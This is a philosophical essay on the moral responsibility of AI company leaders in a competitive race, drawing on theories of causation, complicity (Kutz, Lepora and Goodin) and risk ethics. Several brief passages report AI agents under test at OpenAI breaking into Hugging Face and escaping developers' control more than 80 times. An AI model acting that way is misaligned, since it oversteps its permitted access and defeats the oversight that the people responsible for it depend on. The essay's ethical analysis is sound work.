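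Suppose a leader thinks there is a 2% chance of a flaw that would make any company's system fatal. The leader puts the chance that all four rivals will carry on at 50%, the chance that exactly two will at 30%, and the chance that none will at 20%. If the flaw exists, the leader's average degree of responsibility is

0.5 × 1/5 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4

Multiplying by the 2% chance of the flaw gives a degree of blame of 0.008. If the leader were certain that all four rivals would carry on, it would be 0.004. The comparison makes some sense, because a leader who thinks the rivals may stop has more reason to stop too. But both figures would be the same if the flaw would only break a bottle, so they don't measure how much blame anyone deserves for risking eight billion lives.

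More practically, a leader can use k to see how many rivals would also have to stop before stopping would save anyone. If k is four, the leader needs to persuade four rivals.

The measure also depends on what choices we think each party had. Halpern discusses a case of Wright's in which one polluter releases 15 units of waste, another releases 13, and 14 are enough to injure somebody. If the larger polluter could only release everything or nothing, Halpern does not count the smaller one as a cause, since its 13 units would have been harmless alone and unnecessary alongside the other 15. If the larger polluter could have released 4 units instead, the smaller one's waste would then have been decisive, so the smaller one is a cause with a degree of 1/2. AI companies also have options between everything and nothing, such as slowing down, testing for longer or limiting what they release. The leader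 of a smaller company therefore cannot deny contributing just because a larger company did enough to cause the harm by itself.

### Helping without making a difference

These theories of causation mostly concern harms that have already happened, but a leader deciding whether to stop wants to know whether stopping could do any good. Nefsky argues that it could, even if it would make no difference by itself. In a guest post for the philosophy blog *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) describes a voter who sees her vote as real progress towards a candidate's victory but doesn't expect it to decide the election. Nefsky thinks this voter is getting something right.

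According to Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?*, your act could help to bring about an outcome if it could be part of what causes the outcome and if, when you act, the outcome might still fail to come about at least partly because too few people act in that way. Nefsky illustrates the second condition with a driver who adds money to a parking meter that is already paid up until six o'clock, though she knows that parking is free after six. A warden sees the later time on the meter and does not give her a ticket. Her coins are part of the reason she gets no ticket, but they do not help, because she was never going to get one for lack of coins.

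Whether stopping can help therefore depends on whether the outcome is still open. Nefsky compares two versions of Parfit's water cart, now with ten thousand people who each have a pint to give. In the open version, the thirsty men will get relief only if enough people pour. In the closed version, a machine will fill the rest of the cart whatever anybody does. Nefsky thinks we have a reason to pour in the open version that is missing, or much weaker, in the closed one.

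A leader's withdrawal could likewise help to avert a catastrophe as long as enough rivals might also withdraw, but not if they are certain to carry on. So Nefsky's account provides no objection to racing when the no-difference claim is certainly true and will stay true. She says this is a separate problem, about why anyone should avoid being a cause of a harm that is bound to happen. She includes the case of the two shooters in this problem, along with a case from Bernard Williams that closely resembles Glover's weapons scientist.

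Fanciullo argues that Nefsky's view fails even in open cases. Suppose that a single machine, instead of other people, will add either 9,999 pints to the cart or none. Your pint seems pointless, because the men will hardly notice it either way. But they may go thirsty for lack of water, so the view seems to imply that you have a reason to pour.

Nefsky could answer that a machine does not act, so the men would not go thirsty because too few people *acted*. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 separate machines, each as likely to add its pint as a person would be. This answer implies that you would have no reason to add yours, even if everyone else on Earth were dying of thirst in the desert. In another version, selfish people may slip on a wet floor and spill their pints into the cart. Fanciullo counts these spills as acts, so the same answer would give you a reason to pour. It seems odd for your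 reason to depend on whether the water comes from people slipping or from machines. Fanciullo suspects that other people's intentions are what matter, though he admits this is speculative.

The single-machine case is a serious problem for Nefsky, because it suggests that a possible shortage is not enough to make a contribution useful. But a handful of AI companies differ from ten thousand people with pints of water, none of whom could noticeably relieve anyone's thirst by adding a pint, however many others did. If four of five companies stopped, the fifth could remove all the remaining danger by stopping too. As long as there is some chance that the other four will stop, Kagan's argument from expected harm already gives each leader a reason to stop, and Nefsky's account adds little to it.

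### Making a bad outcome more secure

In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (2021), Mattias Gunnemyr tries to improve the theory of causation so that it explains why we have reasons not to contribute to collective harms and why we can be blamed for contributing. Suppose that a lawn will be ruined if enough people take a short cut across it, though no single crossing ruins it. Gunnemyr says that each crossing makes the lawn's ruin more "secure", meaning closer to happening or further from not happening. On his account, you have a reason not to cross if your crossing makes the ruin more secure and the relevant possibilities include both the lawn being ruined and it not being ruined.

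We can picture security as the number of changes needed to avert the outcome. If four companies each release a fatal system, all four would have had to hold back for everyone to survive. A fifth company that does the same raises the number to five, which makes the catastrophe more secure even if it was already certain to happen. Gunnemyr, unlike Nefsky, can therefore find a reason against joining in even when the others will carry on, as long as their stopping still counts as a relevant possibility.

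That proviso is open to challenge. A leader who says that rivals will never stop could dismiss the possibility that they will as irrelevant, and a critic could reply that the rivals are free to stop tomorrow. We cannot decide which possibilities are relevant by counting changes, so we would need some independent way to do it.

It is also unclear why security matters when it does not affect what happens. If a prisoner sits behind nine locked doors that nobody will ever open, adding a tenth makes his imprisonment more secure but does not seem to harm him. If the tenth door matters because somebody might open the other nine, then it matters because it lowers his chance of escape, and Kagan could object to that too.

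Gunnemyr's account of blame is more persuasive. On this account, a person is blameworthy for an act, an omission or an outcome if and only if one of its causes was the person's poor quality of will towards it, such as not caring enough about the people it affects. If a leader's indifference to the danger leads a company to release a fatal system, the leader is to blame for the deaths. This is true whether one other company or nine also caused them, because the number of companies does not change how indifferent the leader was.

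The account also covers a company whose rival causes the catastrophe first. If the rival's system kills everyone on Monday, the leader whose system would have done so on Friday did not cause the deaths and is not to blame for them. But that leader is to blame for deciding to build the system, because indifference caused that decision. Both leaders are therefore to blame for what they chose to do, though anyone who thinks that equally reckless people deserve equal blame will be uneasy about blaming only one of them for the deaths.

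Some people will find the account too lenient, because a leader who cares deeply about the danger but reasons badly about it might escape blame. Gunnemyr could reply that people who care enough about a danger also reason carefully about it. That reply would justify blaming a leader who avoids bad news or never checks a convenient argument, but not one who makes an honest mistake after careful thought. Perhaps such a leader should escape blame.

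### What the law of toxic exposure adds

Courts have had to decide similar questions about people who fell ill after several companies exposed them to the same danger. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos can cause decades after a person breathes it in. They had breathed asbestos dust while working for more than one employer, and doctors could not tell whose dust had caused the disease. If two employers had exposed a worker equally, the chance that a given employer's dust was responsible was no more than 50%, so the worker could not prove a case against either on the balance of probabilities. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that it was enough to show that an employer had materially increased the worker's risk of getting the disease.

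In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to its contribution to the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker's claim is worth £300,000 and that three employers contributed 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk. If the second employer is bankrupt and uninsured, the worker gets £150,000 from the first and £60,000 from the third, and loses the remaining £90,000. Less than three months later, Parliament reversed this rule for mesothelioma in the Compensation Act 2006. The worker can now claim the full £300,000 from any of the employers, which can then seek contributions from the others.

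The Supreme Court of California divided liability in *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which, like the Michigan case, concerned the drug diethylstilbestrol. Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on the drug, which her mother had taken during pregnancy, but she could not identify which of many manufacturers had made the pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proved that it had not made the pills her mother took.

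An example from Chockler and Halpern helps show why dividing liability this way can be fair. A farmer's spraying raises the chance that a neighbour will catch a cold from 20% to 30%, and each cold costs $300. Among 100 neighbours, we would expect 30 colds, 10 of them caused by the spray. Nobody can tell which 10, but if the farmer pays each of the 30 people $100, a third of the cost of a cold, he pays $3,000 in total, which is the cost of the 10 colds he caused. Dividing liability by market share can work the same way over many cases, with each manufacturer paying for roughly the injuries that its own pills caused.

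These decisions support the view that companies should not escape responsibility just because several of them created the same kind of danger. Suppose a swarm of AI agents wiped out a country's bank records, and investigators could not tell which of five careless companies had built it. Each company could blame the other four, but it would be unjust to leave the victims with nothing for that reason.

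But the decisions do not show that a leader is responsible when the no-difference claim is true, because the judges lacked evidence about who had done the harm. In *Fairchild*, one employer's dust may have been the sole cause of a worker's illness. In *Sindell*, a manufacturer that could prove it had not made the pills owed nothing. A leader who could prove that the company added nothing to the risk could answer the rule in *Fairchild* much more easily than the rule about merging fires.

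The decisions also don't show how to divide blame, which, unlike damages, has no fixed total. In 2006 Parliament changed what employers had to pay, but that had no bearing on how badly they had treated their workers decades earlier.

The employers in *Fairchild* had also broken a duty to protect their workers from dust, regardless of whether their dust caused the disease. An employer that had taken every proper precaution would have owed no compensation, even if some of its dust had reached the worker's lungs. Likewise, blaming an AI leader for contributing to a catastrophe requires a separate argument that the leader was wrong to take part in the race.

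## Kutz on complicity through taking part

Christopher Kutz, of the University of California, Berkeley, bases accountability on what a person joined rather than on the effects of the person's act, the basis used in causal theories of contribution. His book *Complicity* (2000) is largely about people who take part in a wrong too large for any one of them to alter, and he argues that taking part makes each of them accountable for all of it. If he is right, a leader could be accountable for a danger even if the no-difference claim were true.

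Kutz writes about accountability rather than blame. Someone accountable for a wrong owes other people a response, such as an explanation, an apology or remorse. Deserving blame is one form of accountability, but there are milder ones.

### The bombing of Dresden

Kutz's main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* summarizes the facts as Kutz uses them. About 1,000 aircraft with 8,000 crewmen dropped the bombs, and many thousands more people planned and supported the raid. The firestorm sucked the oxygen out of the air, suffocating people in their shelters. Probably 35,000 civilians died in one night, and the raid did not bring victory closer. Later estimates of the deaths are lower, and historians still argue about the raid's military value, but Kutz only needs to assume that the raid was a grave wrong.

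If 999 aircraft had flown instead of 1,000, just as many people would have died. Each crewman can therefore truthfully say that he made no difference and that the outcome was out of his control. Common sense holds a person accountable for a harm only if he made a difference to it, and only if he could control whether it happened. These two principles would clear him, and by the same reasoning they would clear all 8,000 crewmen. Kutz (2000) calls this "the disappearance of individual accountability" in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, the chapter that introduces the problem.

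The crewmen are in much the same position as Parfit's harmless torturers. Parfit looked for the wrong in the effects of the torturers' acts, taken together or one at a time, whereas Kutz looks for it in what each crewman intended.

### Participatory intention and the Complicity Principle

Suppose you buy the wine for a picnic and a friend buys the cheese. Each of you intends to do your part in something you do together, which Kutz calls a participatory intention. Your part is the task you ought to perform if the group is to reach its goal. You are the exclusive author of the wine purchase because only you can say "I bought the wine", but you and your friend share inclusive authorship of the picnic because either of you can say "we had a picnic".

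Kutz deliberately makes this condition easy to meet. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, contrasts it with the views of Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert, who think that acting together requires people to respond to one another, as two friends out for a walk match their pace. Kutz agrees that walking together requires this, but his condition for acting together is only that the participants' goals overlap, because criminal gangs often tell each member as little as possible. A man who leaves a van on a certain corner as his part of the gang's next job is taking part in the robbery even if he never meets the robbers.

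Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, the basis of accountability is that a person who intentionally takes part in a wrong that others do, or a harm they cause, is accountable for what those others do. What the person is accountable for, the object of accountability, is the whole harm or wrong that they do together, "independently of the actual difference I make".

Kutz thinks the difference a crewman makes is irrelevant because of how we explain his act. The crewman flies to Dresden so that the city will burn, just as you buy wine so that there will be a picnic. His goal is the whole raid, and the other crews are carrying out that goal as much as he is, so what they do concerns him too. What he set out to do with them is the same whether or not his own bombs changed the death toll.

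How others should respond to him is still open. Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, describes intentional participation as a threshold. Anyone who crosses it is accountable "in some form", and the form depends on the positions of the participants, the victims and the onlookers. Levine thinks nobody should accuse a Dresden crewman of homicide. But the crewman owes regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany, while somebody who spent the war in Iowa owes none of this. A survivor might refuse to shake the crewman's hand, but a stranger who made a show of refusing would look self-righteous. Similarly, members of the public whom an AI company puts at risk may freely condemn its leader, but a rival chief executive who imposes the same risks would be a hypocrite to do so.

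### Taking part without having any effect

The legal philosopher John Gardner argues in *Complicity and Causality* (2006) that no one can be complicit in a wrong without contributing to it causally, and that accomplices contribute through the people they help. If you pay a hitman, he is the killer, and you are complicit because you got him to kill. If you lend a burglar a crowbar that he uses, you are complicit because it helped him, even if he could have managed without it. But if you shout encouragement that he never hears, you have only tried to encourage him.

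A contribution of this kind need not change the total amount of wrongdoing. An arms dealer may be right that somebody else would make his sales if he didn't. Gardner replies that the dealer must still justify his own sales, and that the sales his competitors lose do not automatically cancel them out. The dealer may cite those lost sales in his defence only if he sold arms in order to prevent them, which he plainly did not. Likewise, an AI leader could cite what rivals would otherwise have done only if he or she joined the race to make it safer.

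According to Levine, Gardner makes a different complaint in his review of Kutz's book, that Kutz neglects the special accountability of people who directly cause a harm. Levine answers that Kutz accepts this accountability and adds complicity to it. That is a fair answer, since Kutz has a separate category for what a person does as exclusive author. But it does not address Gardner's main doubt, whether complicity adds anything when a participant has no effect at all.

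Dresden cannot settle that question. As Petersson points out, a crewman who made no difference to the number of deaths may still have helped to cause the disaster, because his bombs affected how and when the city burned. Petersson finds a clearer test in a television comedy sketch in which a blind young neo-Nazi's mother secretly swaps his swastika badges for innocent symbols. Petersson imagines him joining a demonstration that stirs up some violence. He fully shares the other marchers' intentions, but the sight of him calms things down. Petersson would blame him for trying, but not for the violence.

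Lawson has the opposite intuition about someone who joins a genocide and, despite her best efforts, contributes nothing to the killing. When a lone would-be murderer fails, nobody dies, but the people this woman joined carry out the killing she intended, so her failure excuses her less. Both philosophers would blame the marcher and this woman for something, but they disagree about whether to blame them for the outcome or only for the attempt.

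Saba Bazargan uses Kutz's account of complicity to explain which soldiers in an unjust war are liable to attack, meaning that killing them would not wrong them. In his example, a bank robber posted as a lookout falls asleep, and the other robbers kill two witnesses. The robbery would have gone ahead without her, but Bazargan thinks that she bears some of the liability for the deaths. Critics reply that the others were probably bolder because they believed somebody was keeping watch. If everyone, including the lookout, had known beforehand that she would sleep through the robbery, and her joining had encouraged nobody, it would be much harder to believe that she was liable to be killed, except perhaps for failing to warn the police.

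This is a good objection to killing people for an intention alone. It is a weaker objection to Kutz, who claims only that participants are accountable in some form. But it suggests that joining a group matters mainly because joining usually helps or encourages the other members.

The dispute has little practical importance for AI leaders, since their decisions plainly affect what their companies build. Kutz's account is still useful here because it connects a leader to what thousands of colleagues do, including things the leader may not have known about in detail.

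### Inside the company

Kutz's account seems to hold everyone in a group equally accountable. Lawson reports a dilemma that Margaret Gilbert posed in *Collective Wrongdoing*, her review of Kutz's book. If each crewman in the bombing of Dresden is accountable for the whole raid, we might blame any one of them for the city's destruction, which seems far too harsh. If accountability means only that onlookers may reproach a crewman, the claim is true but tells us very little.

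Kutz's reply uses the example of a company that makes land mines for wars in poor countries. A vice-president sells the mines, an engineer designs their control modules and a clerk ships them. The vice-president has what Kutz calls an executive intention, which covers the whole project and guides other people's tasks. The engineer and the clerk have subsidiary intentions, since they intend only to do their own jobs.

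Lawson argues that the vice-president is more blameworthy than the clerk because she treats the sale of mines as worthwhile in itself, whatever she privately thinks of it. She may care only about her bonus, but to earn it she has to aim at selling mines, choose her actions by whether they sell more and keep track of her success. Her greater blame doesn't depend on her causing more than the clerk does. He may work twelve-hour shifts while she makes an occasional decision, and the mines would never arrive without him. A chief executive who sets out to build the most capable model, hires people for the purpose and monitors their progress is at least as committed to the company's goal as the vice-president is to hers.

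The Complicity Principle covers taking part in a wrong as well as taking part in a harm, so it can apply to the chief executive of an AI company that doesn't aim to cause a catastrophe. A defender of the chief executive will say that the Dresden crews meant to burn a city, while nobody at an AI company means to kill anyone, and a catastrophe would defeat the company's goal of making a useful product. It is true that no company is engaged in a joint project of causing a catastrophe, and that if the catastrophe never happens, nobody will be accountable for it. But a ferry company that overloads its boats doesn't aim at a sinking either. It wants to sell tickets, and a sinking would ruin it. Its manager still takes part intentionally in the overloading, which is wrong whether or not a boat sinks. If it is wrong to expose the public to the risk that AI companies create, which needs a separate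 argument, then their leaders are already taking part in a wrong.

The manager would probably prefer to say he runs a ferry service. Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, warns that people who fear blame tend to choose flattering descriptions of what they do, so we cannot let them decide which description counts. A company leader who has signed a public warning about extinction can hardly claim to have thought of the company's work only as making helpful software.

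Employees often describe their work narrowly. Kutz imagines Miriam, a scientist with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory takes money from the US Defense Department for research that will probably end up in weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she could not keep believing her own disclaimer. Pauer-Studer finds this too optimistic, because some people are very good at deceiving themselves. She would ask whether Miriam's account of her job is coherent, given what the institution does, rather than rely on claims about Miriam's psychology.

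Pauer-Studer's own example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS's internal courts during the Second World War. At some risk to himself, Morgen prosecuted SS officers for corruption and for killing prisoners without orders, and he obtained a warrant for Adolf Eichmann's arrest over some diamonds. He was shocked to discover the mass murder of the Jews, but he stayed in his post. After the war he complained to an American interrogator that he had investigated war crimes just as the Americans were doing. She thinks that he had no intention of taking part in the SS's worst crimes but was complicit all the same. He claimed to be a judge in the ordinary sense, but such a judge aims at justice, which was impossible in a court under Himmler's authority. He was therefore not the kind of judge he claimed to be, and his claim to have kept apart from the SS also fails.

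The same reasoning applies to institutions that are nothing like the SS, such as AI companies. If a company would never delay a release, whatever its tests found, its head of safety could not coherently describe the job as keeping unsafe models from the public. Pauer-Studer's test works best on people who deceive themselves. A judge who cheerfully admitted that he served Himmler and not justice would have described himself coherently, but he would have been at least as complicit as Morgen. We would have to judge him by what he intended or contributed instead.

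### Whether rivals in a race act together

A footrace is a joint act even though the runners compete, because they all want a race to take place and keep to the same course. AI companies, by contrast, would each presumably be glad to have no rivals. Buying wine for a picnic makes little sense if there will be no picnic, but training a model makes sense even if no other company is training one. Rival leaders therefore have no participatory intention towards the race as a whole, so under the Complicity Principle one leader is not accountable for what another's company builds.

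Although Kutz asks only for overlapping goals, the leaders are not acting together just because they all want powerful AI to exist. Each leader would also have to see the company's work as its part in a common effort, and leaders who want to beat their rivals to powerful AI do not see it that way.

An agreement between the companies would change this. In September Amodei proposed that they agree on limits to the pace of progress. If five companies settled on such a limit, they would be setting the pace together, and each leader would be an inclusive author of the risk that remained. Cooperating to make the world safer would thus make the leaders accountable for one another's conduct, which may seem perverse. But the risk would be smaller, and if nobody could have negotiated a stricter limit, they would have a good justification for accepting it. They would have no such justification if the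 limit they chose were too loose to slow anyone down.

Kutz treats harms that nobody plans together in a separate chapter. These include environmental harms, which many people cause without acting together, and cases of facilitation, in which one person aids another's wrong without intending to promote it. According to Lawson, Kutz denies that individual polluters take part in a collective act of pollution. Nobody aims to cause climate change, and it is remote from what drivers think they are doing when they drive.

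Lawson thinks this lets too many people off. He would replace intentional participation with knowing contribution, so that people who know they are adding to a harm are accountable for what they do together, even if none of them wants it. On this view, a driver is accountable for climate change only slightly, and often has a good justification, because life in rich countries nearly requires some driving. Every AI leader who knows about the danger would be accountable for all the danger the companies create together, not just for what their own company adds.

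Lawson's extension keeps Kutz's claim that the difference a person makes does not matter. This is a weakness, because it is hard to see how anyone can contribute to a harm without affecting it. He even supposes that nearby plants would absorb the carbon dioxide from a single car, in which case it is unclear what the driver has contributed. AI leaders cannot use this objection to deny responsibility unless their companies' risks are fully shared, because otherwise each company adds some danger of its own.

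Of the two kinds of unplanned harm, facilitation is closer to the AI race than pollution is. Drivers are mostly strangers who hardly affect one another's driving, whereas AI leaders know who their rivals are, and a company that releases a stronger model shows the others what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. Amodei has admitted that being ahead has this effect. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough for complicity, without any shared purpose or joint action. They would therefore call a leader who knowingly speeds up a rival in this way complicit in any wrong the rival then commits.

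### Engineers, investors and officials

Lepora and Goodin also propose a way to grade complicity. How much blame an accomplice deserves depends on four factors:

- how bad the main wrong is
- how far the accomplice is responsible for contributing, which depends on acting voluntarily, knowing that one is contributing and knowing that the main act is wrong
- how much the accomplice contributes, which depends among other things on how central the contribution is, how close it is to the wrong, whether it is reversible and whether the accomplice helped with the planning
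- how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose

The summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* turns these factors into a formula for blame, which multiplies responsibility, badness and contribution together, then adds responsibility multiplied by shared purpose. A bank teller who hands over the money at gunpoint scores zero for responsibility and so deserves no blame, however much she helped the robbers. The formula is unsuitable for exact calculations. The shared-purpose part leaves out badness, so sharing a vandal's purpose would add as much blame as sharing a bomber's.

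Lepora and Goodin define centrality exactly, as the proportion of the ways the wrong might happen, weighted by their probability, in which the person's act would be essential. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company might release an unsafe model in one of three ways. There is a 6% chance that the chief executive will overrule the safety team, a 3% chance that the chief executive will approve a release without reading the test results, and a 1% chance that an engineer will release the model by mistake. The chief executive's decision is essential in the first two ways, which make up nine tenths of the total probability, so its centrality is nine tenths, and the centrality of the engineer's mistake is one tenth.

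A chief executive who understands the danger scores highly on almost every factor. The main exception is voluntariness, since leaders say competition leaves them little choice. Senior engineers may understand the danger just as well, and those who signed the employees' letter about competitive pressure certainly knew about the race. But most engineers have less say in decisions, and the company can replace them. A few leading researchers, though, may be nearly as central as the chief executive.

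Investors vary even more. A venture capitalist who makes faster releases a condition of funding helps to plan the race, while someone whose pension fund holds a few technology shares contributes very little and may know nothing about it. Levine thinks that if you choose to buy shares in a company whose negligence kills people, that is your moral problem even if you had no reason to know how the company behaved. By Lepora and Goodin's factors, such a shareholder would deserve little or no blame, which seems fairer, at least until the shareholder learns the facts and keeps the shares.

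Public officials usually do not share a company's purpose, and they contribute mostly by allowing things to happen. An official with the power to block a dangerous release could still be as central to it as the chief executive. But officials often know less, because the companies hold the test results. A company leader who says that governments must set the rules therefore cannot shift the blame onto officials while withholding the information they need to set good rules.

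The political theorist Dennis Thompson observes in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that many officials contribute in many different ways to a modern state's decisions, which makes it hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He calls this the problem of many hands. The usual answers are to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, but he thinks both distort responsibility. He would judge each person by what that person caused and willed.

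After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, we would ask, on Thompson's approach, who designed the test, who decided that the agents were safely isolated, what each of them knew, and whether Altman had set priorities that led them to take risks. We might find that several people were heavily implicated. It would have been too quick to blame Altman just because he runs the company, and too vague to blame only the company.

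Several people can each be blamed heavily for the same harm without double counting, because blame has no fixed total. In one of Lawson's examples, three people conspire to stab a man to death. If the police later discovered a fourth conspirator who had planned the attack, the first three would be no less guilty.

Likewise, if an investor turned out to have demanded a reckless release, we would have one more person to blame, but the chief executive who ordered it might be just as blameworthy as before. The demand would reduce the chief executive's blame only if it created enough pressure to count as an excuse. The investor's guilt would be irrelevant to that excuse, because the same pressure from a blameless source, such as a flood that nearly bankrupted the company, would excuse the chief executive just as much.

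## Exposing people to risk without their consent

A leader who takes part in the AI race shares in a wrong only if it is wrong to expose the public to the risk of a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe never happens. Philosophers call a risk that never turns into harm a pure risk, and they disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with imposing one.

### Whether a risk can wrong someone it never harms

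Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. On one view, Beth wrongs Adam because he has a right not to be put in that kind of danger. On the other, the danger matters only because it might have led to harm, and Adam has no special complaint once it has passed.

The crudest version of the second view is actualism, on which the rightness of a risky act depends on what actually happens. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* gives the example of an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it, despite a 50% chance that it will collapse. If the bridge holds, actualism implies that the engineer did the right thing, but this doesn't help an engineer who has to decide beforehand. Kagan's argument from expected harm is better because it evaluates an act by the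 chances at the time. By that standard, Beth acts badly whether or not she hits anybody, so on both views we can blame a leader now.

Views differ on whether benefits to other people can make up for the risk. Suppose a rich man will give a hospital enough money to save two lives if he can first play Russian roulette with his sleeping neighbour. He loads one of a revolver's six chambers, points it at her head and pulls the trigger once. The gun doesn't fire, and he gives the hospital the money. The expected loss was a sixth of a life and he saved two, so if only expected results matter, he did well. His neighbour would still have a serious complaint when she found out. Likewise, a leader who points to the diseases that AI may cure still has to explain why the people at risk should accept the gamble.

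It is harder to say what the neighbour's complaint is. Many philosophers answer that being at risk is itself a harm. Maheshwari's *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (2021) examines two versions of this answer. In the first, risk in itself makes a person's life go worse, by frustrating a preference for safety or by limiting the person's autonomy. In the second, risk makes a person's life go worse only through its effects. Maheshwari rejects the first and thinks that the second explains only a narrow range of cases. Adam's case falls outside that range, since Beth neither frightened him nor changed his plans.

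Placani, in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, is less sceptical, arguing that intentionally imposing a risk on people who have not consented can both wrong and harm them. But a person can have a complaint without having been harmed. If a stranger reads your diary and puts it back, you are no worse off, but the stranger has still wronged you. Adam's complaint against Beth could be of this kind.

If people had a right not to be exposed to any risk, almost every act would be forbidden. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Decker uses it to defend AI development in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. We may run somebody over on the way to work or give a friend the flu, so Decker argues that risking other people's lives does not by itself settle whether an act is wrong. This is true, but it shows only that some risks are acceptable.

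Smith's *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) suggests distinguishing how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A careful driver usually kills someone only if something abnormal happens, such as a sudden brake failure. AI companies do worse by this second standard. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Such a loss of control is therefore no longer abnormal, although one that killed millions of people still would be.

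### Two equally reckless drivers

Suppose Carl drinks as much as Beth and drives just as badly, but he hits and kills a pedestrian who steps into the road. Most people would blame Carl more than Beth, even though he was no more reckless. We seem to judge people partly by things they could not control, although we also think blame requires control. Bernard Williams named this problem moral luck.

Asking what each driver is to blame for removes much of the puzzle. Beth and Carl are equally to blame for driving drunk, but Carl alone must also answer for the pedestrian's death and owes the family an apology. People may still disagree about whether this makes Carl a worse person or only gives him more to answer for.

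As Häggström (2025) recalls in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had this kind of luck. Some of them had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it very unlikely, and the test went ahead in July 1945. The atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know that at the time. In a report dated 1946, three of the physicists still called further work on the question "highly desirable". Because of its date, the report doesn't show what the people in charge had read before the test, but it suggests that the question was still open.

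Häggström was writing about whether Sam Altman should release GPT-5, and OpenAI released it that same month. The world survived, but that is weak evidence about how dangerous the release was. Suppose you had thought beforehand that the risk of catastrophe was equally likely to be 1% or 25%. Survival was the more likely outcome in both cases, so it should lower your confidence in the 25% figure only from 50% to about 43%.

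If a company might kill everyone, the only blame anyone could ever express toward its leader is for the risk, because nobody would be left after the catastrophe to blame the leader for the deaths.

### The taxi and the opening bridge

Häggström asks readers to imagine sitting in the back of a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to open for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse.

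Häggström then compares the taxi driver to Altman and finds three differences, each of which he thinks gives Altman more reason for restraint. Nobody has a reliable figure for the risk of releasing an AI model, the stakes are far greater, and the driver asks his passengers for permission. He is clearly right about permission. The larger stakes are less decisive, because the possible benefits are larger too. For example, a passenger having a heart attack might well tell the driver to jump if there were a hospital on the other side of the bridge.

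The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reasons similarly. He proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. He defends this figure by arguing that many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from some of them. Häggström does not give an exact figure for himself, but says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be a double-digit percentage.

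He also warns against applying such a limit to one release at a time. If Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take another with GPT-6, and other companies may do the same with their own models. If the risks are independent, the chance of extinction after *n* releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 18% after ten releases and more than 50% after 35. To keep the total risk from 35 releases within 2%, each release could carry a risk of no more than about 0.06%. Aaronson's limit is for AI development as a whole, so a company that applies it to each model separately is not following his proposal.

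A limit on releases would also miss some of the danger. A company has to run a model to test it, and Häggström points out that this can be dangerous before the public has any access. A year later, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing.

The Faust parameter has another weakness as a guide for leaders, because it measures the risk one person is willing to accept. Aaronson may accept a 2% risk to his own life, but neither he nor Altman can accept that risk for Aaronson's neighbours.

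Häggström suggests four reasons why the leaders carry on: somebody else would build the technology anyway, their own company should get there first, their staff can handle the danger, and the market rewards speed. He thinks all four play a part, but stresses that explaining conduct does not automatically excuse it. A burglar's debts may explain why he broke into a house without making him any less responsible. An explanation excuses someone only if it also shows that they lacked knowledge or control.

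### Who could consent for eight billion people

Doctors must normally get a patient's informed consent before a risky operation. Demanding the same of AI companies is natural, since nobody can avoid an AI catastrophe by refusing to use their products. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, similarly contrasts the danger from a liquefied gas plant, which others tend to impose on us, with the danger from eating saturated fat, which we mostly choose for ourselves.

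Häggström discusses a problem that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has identified with extending the medical rule of informed consent to whole societies. If everyone affected must consent, everyone has a veto. Even if only one person in a million objected to a project that affected the whole world, there would be 8,000 vetoes. This would block most large projects and much of the technological progress that has made people richer. But if a project goes ahead despite objections, the objectors cannot opt out, so Hansson thinks that we should not call the procedure informed consent.

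One substitute for individual consent is democratic authorisation. Häggström says that this would require elections in which the risk from AI was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and in 2025 he thought neither condition was met. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the Democrats won back control of the US Congress in November 2026 while calling for AI regulation. That is some progress, but it is not a decision to accept the risk. Nor does a government authorise a risk by failing to ban it. Even a clear American vote to accept the risk would leave out most of the people exposed to it, since fewer than one in twenty live in the United States.

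Democratic consent also depends on what voters know. A company that hides its accidents cannot claim that the public has accepted the danger.

Hansson proposes a fair exchange of risks and benefits instead. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, he starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but holds that this right is overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. This answers Decker's examples well. You put me at risk when you drive to work, I do the same to you, and we are both better off than if nobody could drive.

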